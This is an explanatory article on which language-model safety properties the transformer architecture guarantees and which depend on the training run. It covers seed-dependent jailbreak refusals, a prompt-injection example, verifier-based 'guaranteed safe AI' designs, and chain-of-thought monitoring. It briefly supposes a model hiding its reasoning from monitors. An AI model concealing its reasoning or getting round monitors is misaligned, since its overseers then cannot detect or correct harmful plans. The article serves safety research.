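# Which safety properties an AI model's architecture guarantees and which depend on the training run

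## The parts of a training run and four kinds of property

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Some properties of the model follow from how its designers structured the function, and would hold whatever the weights were. Others depend on the weights that a particular training run produced.

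The transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, has properties of both sorts. It handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and in the standard design for generating text, it cannot use tokens that come later in the row when it predicts the next one. A mask multiplies the contribution of every later token by zero, whatever the model's weights are. But which harmful requests the model refuses can change when the whole training is repeated with a different random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models of one billion weights that were trained in the same way on the same data and differed only in their seeds. Across 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request, the models' rates of non-refusal correlated at 0.811 on average. The correlation was 0.984 for pairs that shared the long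 first stage of training and differed only in the seed of the later stage.

### What the developer chooses and what training finds

The *architecture* is the layout of the function, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer computes, and which parts feed which. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete description of one. The model is a transformer with 1.61 billion weights. Most of its layers can use only the last 512 tokens, while every fifth layer and the final one can use everything that came before. All of this was written down before training began. The *weights* are the strengths of the connections between the network's units, and the architecture fixes only how many there are and where each one goes.

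The *objective* is the score that training optimizes, usually a *loss*, where lower is better. In the first stage of a language model's training, the loss on one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is one half and 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. Averaging this loss over the *data*, which may contain trillions of tokens, gives a single number $L(\theta)$ for any setting $\theta$ of the weights.

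The *optimiser* is the procedure that lowers this number. It takes a small batch of text, works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a little that way. In its simplest version one step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k),$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on batch $k$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Training repeats the step many thousands of times. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, and each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. Donaghy and colleagues released one for every 100 steps.

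A chatbot is trained in more than one stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *pretraining* on a huge and varied body of data, which produces a *base model*, and *post-training*, which refines that model for its use. Post-training can mean further training on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), training on pairs of answers in which one is better (preference optimisation), or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Each stage has its own data and its own loss, so any claim about what "the objective" ensures has to name the stage. In Chang and colleagues' models, the examples of refusal came during supervised fine-tuning, after pretraining.

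A *recipe* is everything a developer chooses before training: architecture, objective, data, optimiser and settings. A *run* is one complete execution of a recipe, and it ends with one set of weights.

The *training distribution* is the range of examples that the training data is drawn from, together with how common each kind is. Users' prompts can fall outside it, for example when someone disguises a harmful request in a way that nobody had thought of when the developer gathered the data. The loss doesn't measure how the model responds to such prompts, so many settings of the weights can have the same loss but produce different responses to them. Researchers call this underspecification.

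### Where chance enters a run

Two runs of the same recipe rarely end with the same weights. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the sources of randomness. Software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the data. In OPEN-1B, random draws decide which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplies the next document, and the order in which each source's documents appear. Image models often train on randomly flipped or cropped copies of pictures. Some recipes add dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal outputs to zero during training to stop the network from fitting its examples too closely. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) compares dropout to training many differently built networks in parallel.

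A *seed*, the number from which the computer generates its random draws, controls all of these. The same seed with the same software on the same machine gives the same starting weights and the same order of data.

Hardware is another source of variation, and no seed controls it. Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks split a long sum into thousands of parts, and the order in which they combine those parts can vary from one execution to the next.

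Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with every source of chance held fixed, but before the second run they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, a change on the scale of −0.0066514308 becoming −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the two models' accuracies were ten percentage points apart. Both finished at about 90% accuracy, but they were different models. Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 models for each source of chance, varying only that source. Whichever source they varied, including hardware, pairs of finished models disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images. It seems that training is unstable enough to turn any change in the weights, however small, into a different final model. The final model's sensitivity to the details and order of events during training is called path dependence.

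*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) isolates the effect of hardware more directly. With all other sources of randomness removed, repeated runs on a CPU gave identical predictions, while on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps. The same seems to be true of language models. Chang and colleagues did two pretraining runs from one seed on the same kind of machine, and the models' non-refusal rates correlated at 0.851, barely more than those of models with different seeds.

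Engineers can remove the randomness that hardware introduces if they accept slower training. Donaghy and colleagues make every kind of machine compute each sum in the same order, and anyone can now replay any single step of OPEN-1B's training and compare the result bit for bit. The training system of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A developer who controls every source of randomness gets the same model twice, but that model is still one of many that the recipe could have produced. Another seed might have produced a model that refuses different requests.

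### Chance when a finished model answers

Once training is over the weights stop moving, and chance of a different sort comes in. For a given text the model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token $i$. Software turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and draws a token accordingly. $T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose a reply can open only with "Sorry", which has a score of 2, or "Sure", which has a score of 1. At temperature 1 the reply opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.3 it does so 97% of the time. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

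Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this affects refusal. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion weights, five times at each temperature, and had another language model label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1, the five labels were not all the same for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests, depending on the model, with a mean of 19.4%. At temperature 0, the range was 4.9% to 12.0%, with a mean of 7.8%.

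In theory, the temperature-0 figure should be zero. Some of it is labelling noise. For one of the four models, at least 9 of the 81 requests with mixed labels had five identical answers that the judging model labelled differently. Much of the rest probably comes from rounding again. Thinking Machines collected 1,000 answers from one large model to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order of the additions, and so the rounding. With software that kept the order the same under any load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

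Neither experiment bears on training, since each model's weights stayed the same. Randomness in sampling and randomness in training are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "seed" for both. Larsen's seeds set the draws of tokens, while Chang and colleagues' seeds set up training. Someone who sends a request once to each of two models, and gets one refusal and one answer, cannot tell whether the difference came from sampling or training. Treating a rate as the property avoids this problem. "Refuses this request in at least 95% of tries at temperature 1" is either true or false of a given set of weights, whatever happens on any single try. Similarly, Chang and colleagues took 20 answers to every prompt from every model, compared the rates, and corrected for the noise that 20 answers leave.

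### The four kinds

Let $\theta(R, \omega)$ be the weights a developer gets by running recipe $R$ with random factors $\omega$. These factors are the starting weights, the order of the data, any dropout and hardware rounding, but not sampling randomness. Let $P$ be a property that any given set of weights either has or lacks.

- An **architectural guarantee** holds for every setting of the weights that the architecture allows: $P(\theta)$ for all $\theta$. Weights picked at random, with no training, would have it too.
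- An **objective-entailed property** holds for every model that fully achieves the training objective on the training distribution: $P(\theta)$ for all $\theta$ that minimise $L$.
- A **recurrent property** turns up in nearly every run of the recipe, although other weights would lack it: $\Pr_\omega[P(\theta(R,\omega))]$ is close to 1.
- A **run-dependent property** turns up in some runs and not in others: the same probability lies well inside 0 and 1.

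A property that the architecture guarantees will hold for every minimiser and in every training run, so it makes sense to classify it as a guarantee even though it also meets the conditions for the objective-entailed and recurrent categories. Those two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Real training stops short of the lowest possible loss, so most runs could lack a property that every minimiser has. There might also be a minimiser that the optimiser never reaches and that lacks a property found in every run.

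The border between recurrent and run-dependent is a matter of judgement. A property with a probability of 99% is clearly recurrent and one with 50% is clearly run-dependent, but 90% could be either, and for a dangerous failure one bad run in ten may be too many. The probability also depends on the training recipe and isn't a property of a single model. If the recipe starts from a finished base model, $\omega$ covers only the randomness in post-training, so a property can be recurrent across those runs but vary between full runs that start from scratch. Chang and colleagues' two correlations, 0.984 and 0.811, suggest this.

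### Five properties of one chatbot

A developer might take a model with the standard masked architecture, pretrain it on web text, post-train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and offer it as a chatbot through an app.

That no later token affects its predictions is an architectural guarantee, for the reason given at the start.

One objective-entailed property is that the base model's probabilities match the real frequencies in text like its training text. Suppose the next token after some phrase is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" the probability $p$ has an expected loss of $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The same is true for every phrase, provided the architecture is flexible enough to fit them all at once. Post-training changes the objective, which also changes the grounds for expecting the match.

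The chatbot's refusal of a blunt request for something plainly harmful is probably recurrent. All of Chang and colleagues' 150 models tended to refuse the plainest requests, though a network with random weights would refuse nothing. Whether the chatbot refuses a particular request in disguise is run-dependent for many disguises. The two properties fall into different classes because the first is described more broadly than the second. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern outside safety when they fine-tuned one small language model with five seeds on a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed at about 85%, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point, yet two of the resulting models gave different answers to about one question in twenty.

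The property "keeps no memory between conversations" is hard to classify. For the model by itself, it looks like an architectural guarantee, because the weights do not change in use and the model's only input is the text that the software supplies. Nothing from Monday's conversation can reach Tuesday's unless someone puts it into that text or trains the model on it. Even within a conversation, the software normally has to supply the earlier messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the whole history again with every new message.

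Now the developer attaches a memory tool. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a version in which the model can output requests to create, read, edit and delete files. The developer's application carries out these requests on its own storage, and the files remain available in the next conversation. The model automatically receives an instruction to check them before doing anything else. Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* reports that Anthropic gave all Claude users a similar feature, persistent memory, in March 2026.

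The network has not changed, and its output still depends only on its weights and the text in front of it. The sentence about the chatbot, however, is now false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI *model*, such as GPT-5, from an AI *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, web access and other software. The guarantee always applied to the model, and it covered the system only while the system added no storage of its own.

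With the tool in place, whether a fact is kept until Tuesday depends partly on what the model writes down, which depends on training. Anthropic tells programmers that Claude "usually" refuses to write sensitive information to the files, and advises those who need a stronger safeguard to have their own code remove it before saving. The refusal is a tendency in the weights, and only repeated training runs would show whether it is recurrent or run-dependent. The programmers' code works the same way whatever the weights are, but it removes only the sensitive information it recognises.

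### What each kind needs by way of evidence

The evidence a safety claim needs depends on the class of property. An architectural guarantee needs an argument about the design and a check that the software implements it. Tests of the trained model can expose a bug, but they add little to the argument. The guarantee carries over to every other model with the same architecture. An objective-entailed property needs a proof about the loss, a measurement of how near training came to the minimum, and some reason to think that the prompts in use resemble the training distribution. This last requirement is often the weak point in safety, because attackers look for prompts that don't resemble it. For a run-dependent property, the only direct evidence is a test of the weights that people will use, and the developer has to test again after retraining, even if the recipe is unchanged.

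A recurrent property would let a developer test a few runs and trust the next one, but establishing that a property is recurrent takes many runs. If a fraction $f$ of runs lack the property, the chance that $n$ independent runs all have it is $(1-f)^n$. Even if $f$ were 26%, there would be about a 5% chance that ten runs would all have the property. Showing with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. Chang and colleagues cite another group's ten pretraining runs of a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

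## Properties that hold whatever weights training finds

An architecture guarantees a property if the property can be proved from the formulas that the network computes with every weight treated as an unknown, just as $x^2+1$ can be proved positive for every real $x$. The property then holds for whatever weights training finds, and even for weights chosen maliciously.

### Causal masking

Inside a transformer, each position in the text has a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer updates these vectors. Positions exchange information in a step called attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey, give its equations, which in slightly simpler notation are

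$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of the vectors $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$. The score $s_{ij}$ determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The second formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and $y_i$ is the resulting weighted average. Training sets the four matrices $W$.

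In a model that generates text, the mask replaces $s_{ij}$ with $-\infty$ whenever $j$ comes after $i$. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, the share $\alpha_{ij}$ is then exactly zero. This holds for any values in the matrices, because the mask overwrites the score they produce.

Induction extends this result from a single layer to a model with dozens of layers, so information from a later token can't reach an earlier position even by passing through several layers. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ depends only on token $i$ and its position. Suppose that after some layer, the vector at every position $j$ depends only on tokens 1 to $j$. In the next layer, position $i$ combines vectors from positions up to $i$, and these depend only on tokens up to $i$. The other steps in a layer work on each position separately. So the property holds after every layer, however many there are.

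Encoder models such as BERT, which classify text and don't generate it, have the same equations without the mask, and they lack the property.

The guarantee has limited value for safety. A chatbot's reply comes after the whole prompt, so every word of the reply can depend on every word of the prompt, including an instruction that an attacker hid in the last line of a web page. The mask protects only the computation at positions before that line.

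### Symmetry

Suppose a designer removes both the mask and the position codes (numbers added to each token's vector to mark its place) from the same equations. Each token's starting vector then depends only on which token it is. Each $y_i$ is a sum over positions, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. Shuffling the tokens therefore shuffles the vectors in every layer in the same way, but doesn't otherwise change them. The network gives "dog" the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", so no training could make its outputs distinguish who bit whom.

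Restoring the position codes removes this insensitivity to order, as does restoring the mask if the model has at least two layers. In the first masked layer, the last position only averages over an unordered collection of earlier tokens. But that layer also gives each earlier position a vector that depends on the tokens before it, so order makes a difference in the second layer. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that models with a simplified form of attention, a mask and no position codes can recognise any pattern that first-order logic can express in terms of which symbol precedes which.

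Symmetry can also be useful. When a language model judges which of two answers is better and reads both in one prompt, its verdict may depend on which answer comes first. A designer can avoid this with a network that reads one answer at a time and gives it a score $r$. The probability that A is better than B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

and swapping the answers turns $P$ into exactly $1-P$. The judge has no order bias for any weights. With random weights it has no judgement either.

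### Networks with limited sensitivity

An image classifier may change its answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. One defence is to limit how fast the output can change. A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert \quad\text{for all inputs } x, x',$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of scores for the possible labels and the distances are ordinary straight-line distances.

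Suppose the top label leads the runner-up by a margin $m$. To change the answer, an attacker has to close a gap of at least $m$ between the top score and some other score. The shortest way to close a gap of exactly $m$ is for the top score to fall by $m/2$ while the other rises by $m/2$, which moves the output by $\sqrt{(m/2)^2+(m/2)^2} = m/\sqrt2$. The output moves at most $L$ times as far as the input. The label therefore cannot change as long as the input moves less than

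$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

This distance is the certified radius. With $m=2$ and $L=1$ it is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. In a greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so it can't alter the label. Adding 0.01 to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image is also a change of length 1 and can't alter the label either. Turning two pixels from black to white is a change of length $\sqrt2$, which equals the radius, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

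Designers can bound $L$ before training by bounding each layer's constant, because the constants of successive layers multiply. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its largest singular value. If the network divides every matrix by this value before using it, and the steps in between never increase distances, then $L\le1$ for the whole network. This bound holds however training changes the matrices, because the division is applied to the trained values.

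The architecture fixes only $L$, while the margin is learned. If training leaves a margin of 0.02 on some image, the certified radius there is about 0.014, which is of little use. The certificate also doesn't show that the label is right, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

This is hard to carry over to language models. Plain attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its scores are products of inputs and so change faster as the inputs get larger. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists often assume a bound for this reason. Even with a bound, the distance between two prompts' vectors is a poor measure of what matters for safety. Rewording a harmful request may change its vectors much more than replacing "do" with "don't" would.

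### What a small one-layer transformer cannot compute

An architecture can guarantee that a model is unable to do a particular task. In the induction-head task, the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. After "A B … A", the answer is B. Attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step within a layer) that do this form in models with two or more layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer cannot do it unless it is very large.

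The proof uses a communication puzzle. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1,\dots,f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and wants the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice can send him one message, without knowing $i^*$. For Bob to always get the right bit, her message must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would share a message, and Bob would give the wrong answer for one of them when $i^*$ is a position where they differ.

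Now suppose some one-layer transformer solves the induction-head task. Alice and Bob can use it to solve their puzzle. They lay out a sequence of $n = 2k+1$ symbols,

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \dots e_k\, f_k\, ?$$

in which Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. If Alice's string is 101 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The last symbol is "?", and the earlier "?" stands right before the bit that Bob wants, so the transformer's correct output at the end is that bit.

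At the last position, each head computes a weighted average over the whole sequence. The contribution of any position depends only on the symbol there, its place, and the final "?", which both players know. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her own symbols and send Bob the totals, and Bob can add his and finish the calculation. For a layer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits per number, her message takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work,

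$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The size of the layer has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, whatever the weights are. Sanford and colleagues allow the scores and contributions to be computed by arbitrary functions, so the theorem covers every layer that training could produce, as well as layers that it couldn't.

Two layers are enough, with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In the first layer, every position can copy the token before it, and in the second, the last position can find the position whose copied token matches its own token. A single layer cannot link each $f_i$ to its neighbour $e_i$ before it adds everything up.

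For 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, $hmp$ is 65,536, so the theorem rules out the task only for sequences longer than about $131{,}000 \times C$ tokens. The theorem also limits only the product of these three quantities. As *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out, bounds of this type don't show that a given number of heads must fail regardless of their width and precision. The method does extend to other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) cites the same limit for checking whether brackets match, and *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) uses a communication argument for models with several layers, on a task that chains several functions together.

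### Limits from Boolean circuits

A broader set of bounds compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that Boolean circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't depend on input length and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. The circuits can use AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. AC⁰ is defined the same way, but without MAJORITY gates.

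Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, showed that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its number of layers is fixed and its numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. Proofs of this kind replace each arithmetic step with a small, equivalent Boolean circuit and then connect these circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. The weights are constants inside the circuit, so the limit holds whatever their values are.

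If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, then such a transformer cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size. Whether TC⁰ is smaller than P is still an open question, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note. Whether P equals NP is also open, for similar reasons. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that a proof that P and NP differ would have to show, among other things, that "every possible set of weights" fails on some problem. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Fortnow judged in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the same blog, that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

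The limits also depend on whether the model can read its own earlier output. Merrill and Sabharwal's result doesn't apply to models that can, which include every chatbot. Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, makes a large difference to the limits. The table gives some of the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

| Precision | Written intermediate steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
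|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, or about $\log n$ | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ bits | None, or about $\log n$ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ bits, with a simplified attention | Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

The result in the first row doesn't depend on a conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that MAJORITY, the problem of deciding whether most of the input bits are 1, lies outside AC⁰. A transformer with fixed precision and no written steps therefore can't solve it for inputs of every length. An even average over $n$ positions gives each a share of $1/n$, which eventually becomes too small to represent at fixed precision.

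Real hardware has fixed precision, but these results hold only for sufficiently long inputs, so a model might still solve every instance that fits into its context window. Greater precision probably wouldn't overcome the limits, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the TC⁰ bound to precision far beyond anything practical. Greater depth might overcome them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that, for transformers whose input includes extra blank tokens, the matching Boolean circuits grow deeper if the model repeats the same layers and the number of repetitions grows with a power of $\log n$.

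### Why most guarantees are limits

Most of these results describe something a network cannot do, because a guarantee has to hold for every setting of the weights, including all zeros. A transformer whose weights are all zero gives every token the same probability after every prompt. It doesn't answer correctly or refuse harmful requests, so the architecture can't guarantee either behavior.

The softmax formula turns a model's scores into probabilities. Because every $e^{z_i/T}$ is greater than zero, every token has some chance of coming next at any temperature above zero. In exact arithmetic, training can therefore make the probability of a given harmful sentence very small, but not zero.

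A developer who needs a strict "never" has to add something other than trained weights. Software can set a token's score to $-\infty$, as the mask does, so that the model never outputs that token. This guarantee helps the developer, but its value is limited because harmful instructions rarely depend on any single token.

### A property of almost all weights

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer language model is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors at the last position. This is close to an architectural guarantee but does not quite meet the definition.

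For two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, let $h(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their final vectors when the weights are $\theta$, so that a collision means $h(\theta)=0$. The function $h$ is real-analytic, which means roughly that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as $y-x^2$ is zero only on a curve, which has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two vectors differ, so $h$ isn't zero everywhere. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore have probability zero of producing a collision. Training preserves this because, outside another set with no volume, a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of weights but can't flatten it to zero volume.

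The proof assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that training takes finitely many steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that all the network's components are analytic. The last assumption excludes ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero and whose graph therefore has a corner.

Exceptions to injectivity are easy to build by hand. If two tokens have the same starting vector, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Because injectivity doesn't hold for every setting of the weights, it is strictly a recurrent property, with a probability of exactly 1. In practice it still seems closer to a guarantee, because the evidence for it is a proof about the architecture and the update rule rather than a count of training runs.

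The theorem is true of an idealised model with exact real numbers, but a real computer stores each number in finitely many bits. If the last vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a vector. Strict injectivity therefore fails for long prompts, although the colliding prompts may all be gibberish that nobody will ever type. Alice failed for the same reason, and Merrill and Sabharwal had already remarked that a single vector can't hold a long text without loss.

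Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from web pages, Wikipedia and code, and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, well above the collision threshold of 0.000001. Rounding the weights to 4 bits caused no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the vectors themselves to 4 bits caused a modest number of collisions, while rounding them to 8 bits caused none.

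Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer, so a company that stores these vectors is in effect storing what its users typed. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, so the algorithm can find the tokens one at a time by trying candidates until the vector matches. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

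Injectivity is less informative about what a model will do. It ensures that different prompts produce different final vectors, but the difference between the vectors may not affect the model's next word.

### When the guarantee covers the wrong thing

Concept-bottleneck models are meant to make a network's reasons readable. For example, one part of the network takes a picture of a bird and gives scores between 0 and 1 for named concepts such as "hooked beak" and "red wings". A second part receives only these scores and predicts the species. The architecture therefore guarantees that every prediction passes through the scores for the named concepts. This does not by itself show that the concepts explain the prediction.

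A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose two equally common species both have hooked beaks and the same answers for every other concept, but only one lives near water. If the beak score is 0.99 for both, the second part can do no better than chance at telling them apart, and its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per picture. The first part could instead output 0.90 when there is water in the background and 0.99 when there isn't. Both scores still indicate a hooked beak. The average loss on the concept rises only from 0.01 to 0.06, while the loss on the species can fall almost to zero. If the developer trains both parts together and gives the two losses equal weight, the total drops from about 0.70 to 0.06, so training favours this encoding.

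Researchers call this *leakage*. A person who checks the model sees a correct answer about the beak and does not learn that the background determined the predicted species. Correcting the model can also introduce an error, since someone who confirms the beak and raises the score from 0.90 to 1 would switch the prediction to the wrong bird.

The wiring guarantee holds, but it covers only the route that information takes, not what the information means. A designer can strengthen it by rounding every score to 0 or 1, which limits each concept to one bit whatever the weights are. The network could then pass on information about the background only by giving wrong answers about the concepts, which an ordinary accuracy test could catch. Alternatively, the developer can train the first part on the concept labels alone. Training then no longer rewards leakage, but this protection depends on how the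 model is trained, so it isn't an architectural guarantee.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

A more ambitious proposal puts the guarantee outside the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* represents the possible effects of an action mathematically. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* allows an action only if there is a proof that it meets the specification, or, in some versions, that it does so with at least a stated probability.

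In the simplest case, let $W(a)$ be the set of outcomes that the world model allows for action $a$, and let $S$ be the set of acceptable outcomes. The verifier passes $a$ only if $W(a)\subseteq S$. If the real outcome always lies in $W(a)$, every action that passes is safe. This argument doesn't depend on the weights of the AI that proposed the action, so the guarantee holds even for a model that is trying to cause harm, as long as the model cannot bypass the verifier. Advocates say that powerful AI needs this kind of assurance because testers can never try every input, and that society already demands rigorous evidence of safety for aircraft and nuclear plants.

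Critics doubt that anyone can supply $W$ and $S$ for the cases that matter most. Suppose an outcome is acceptable only if the AI doesn't manipulate its user. The world model would have to include every way a text could affect a reader, without being so broad that the verifier blocks every text. Nobody knows how to write such a model, or how to define manipulation formally. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), approaching the problem from safety engineering in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, similarly write that for general-purpose assistants "it is not easy to specify correctness, nor to check for it".

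Advocates reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a checker could reject any genetic sequence whose proteins might get a virus into a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the whole body. They add that a specification can rule out particular dangerous states without defining harm in general. They concede that chatbots are a poor fit and point to electrical grids, supply chains and critical software as better ones.

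Advocates and critics also disagree about what "guarantee" means. Some advocates want to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if something unexpected happens. A critic has objected that a real guarantee would make this pointless. But the proof is about the world model, and the monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. This design is sensible, but its guarantee holds in the real world only if the world model is right, which no proof covers.

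Bloomfield and Rushby also want checks outside the AI, with several independent safeguards so that a single failure can't cause an accident. They don't expect a proof for most general-purpose systems, and they accept that the checker may itself have to be an AI. The two camps could build similar systems for a power grid. They disagree more about how much valuable work has outcomes that anyone can specify well enough for a proof.

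Advocates also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and the evidence so far supports them, as Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP illustrates. But mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of that problem decades before anyone could prove it, whereas "does not manipulate the user" still has no exact statement to prove.

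## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems that it couldn't solve silently, as the complexity bounds above imply. Developers use this for safety by reading a model's chain of thought, or having a second model read it, to look for harmful plans before the model acts on them. This only helps if the important reasoning appears in the text. The argument that it must appear there relies on one fact about the architecture and several about training, and it is the most developed safety case that combines the two.

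### Having to write and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal how a model reached its answer. The first, necessity, is that a transformer has to use the text as working memory when a task is hard enough. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. According to the paper, propensity is more fragile, since a model that wanted to hide its thoughts might stop writing them down.

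A transformer must write tokens to carry out a calculation that needs more successive steps than one pass through its layers allows. While it computes one token, information moves only upwards, from each layer to the next. Attention can fetch information from earlier positions, but each fetch uses up a layer. Whatever reaches the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token, which the model then reads along with the rest of the text. This requirement holds for all weights, so it is an architectural guarantee. As with concept-bottleneck models, though, the guarantee covers only the path the information takes. Training determines whether the tokens form readable sentences and whether those sentences describe the reasoning.

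The architecture does not guarantee a model's propensity to explain its reasoning, because a network with random weights has no such tendency. The propensity is therefore a recurrent property at best. If it varied between runs of the same recipe, it would be run-dependent, and checking this would require training a reasoning model several times with that recipe.

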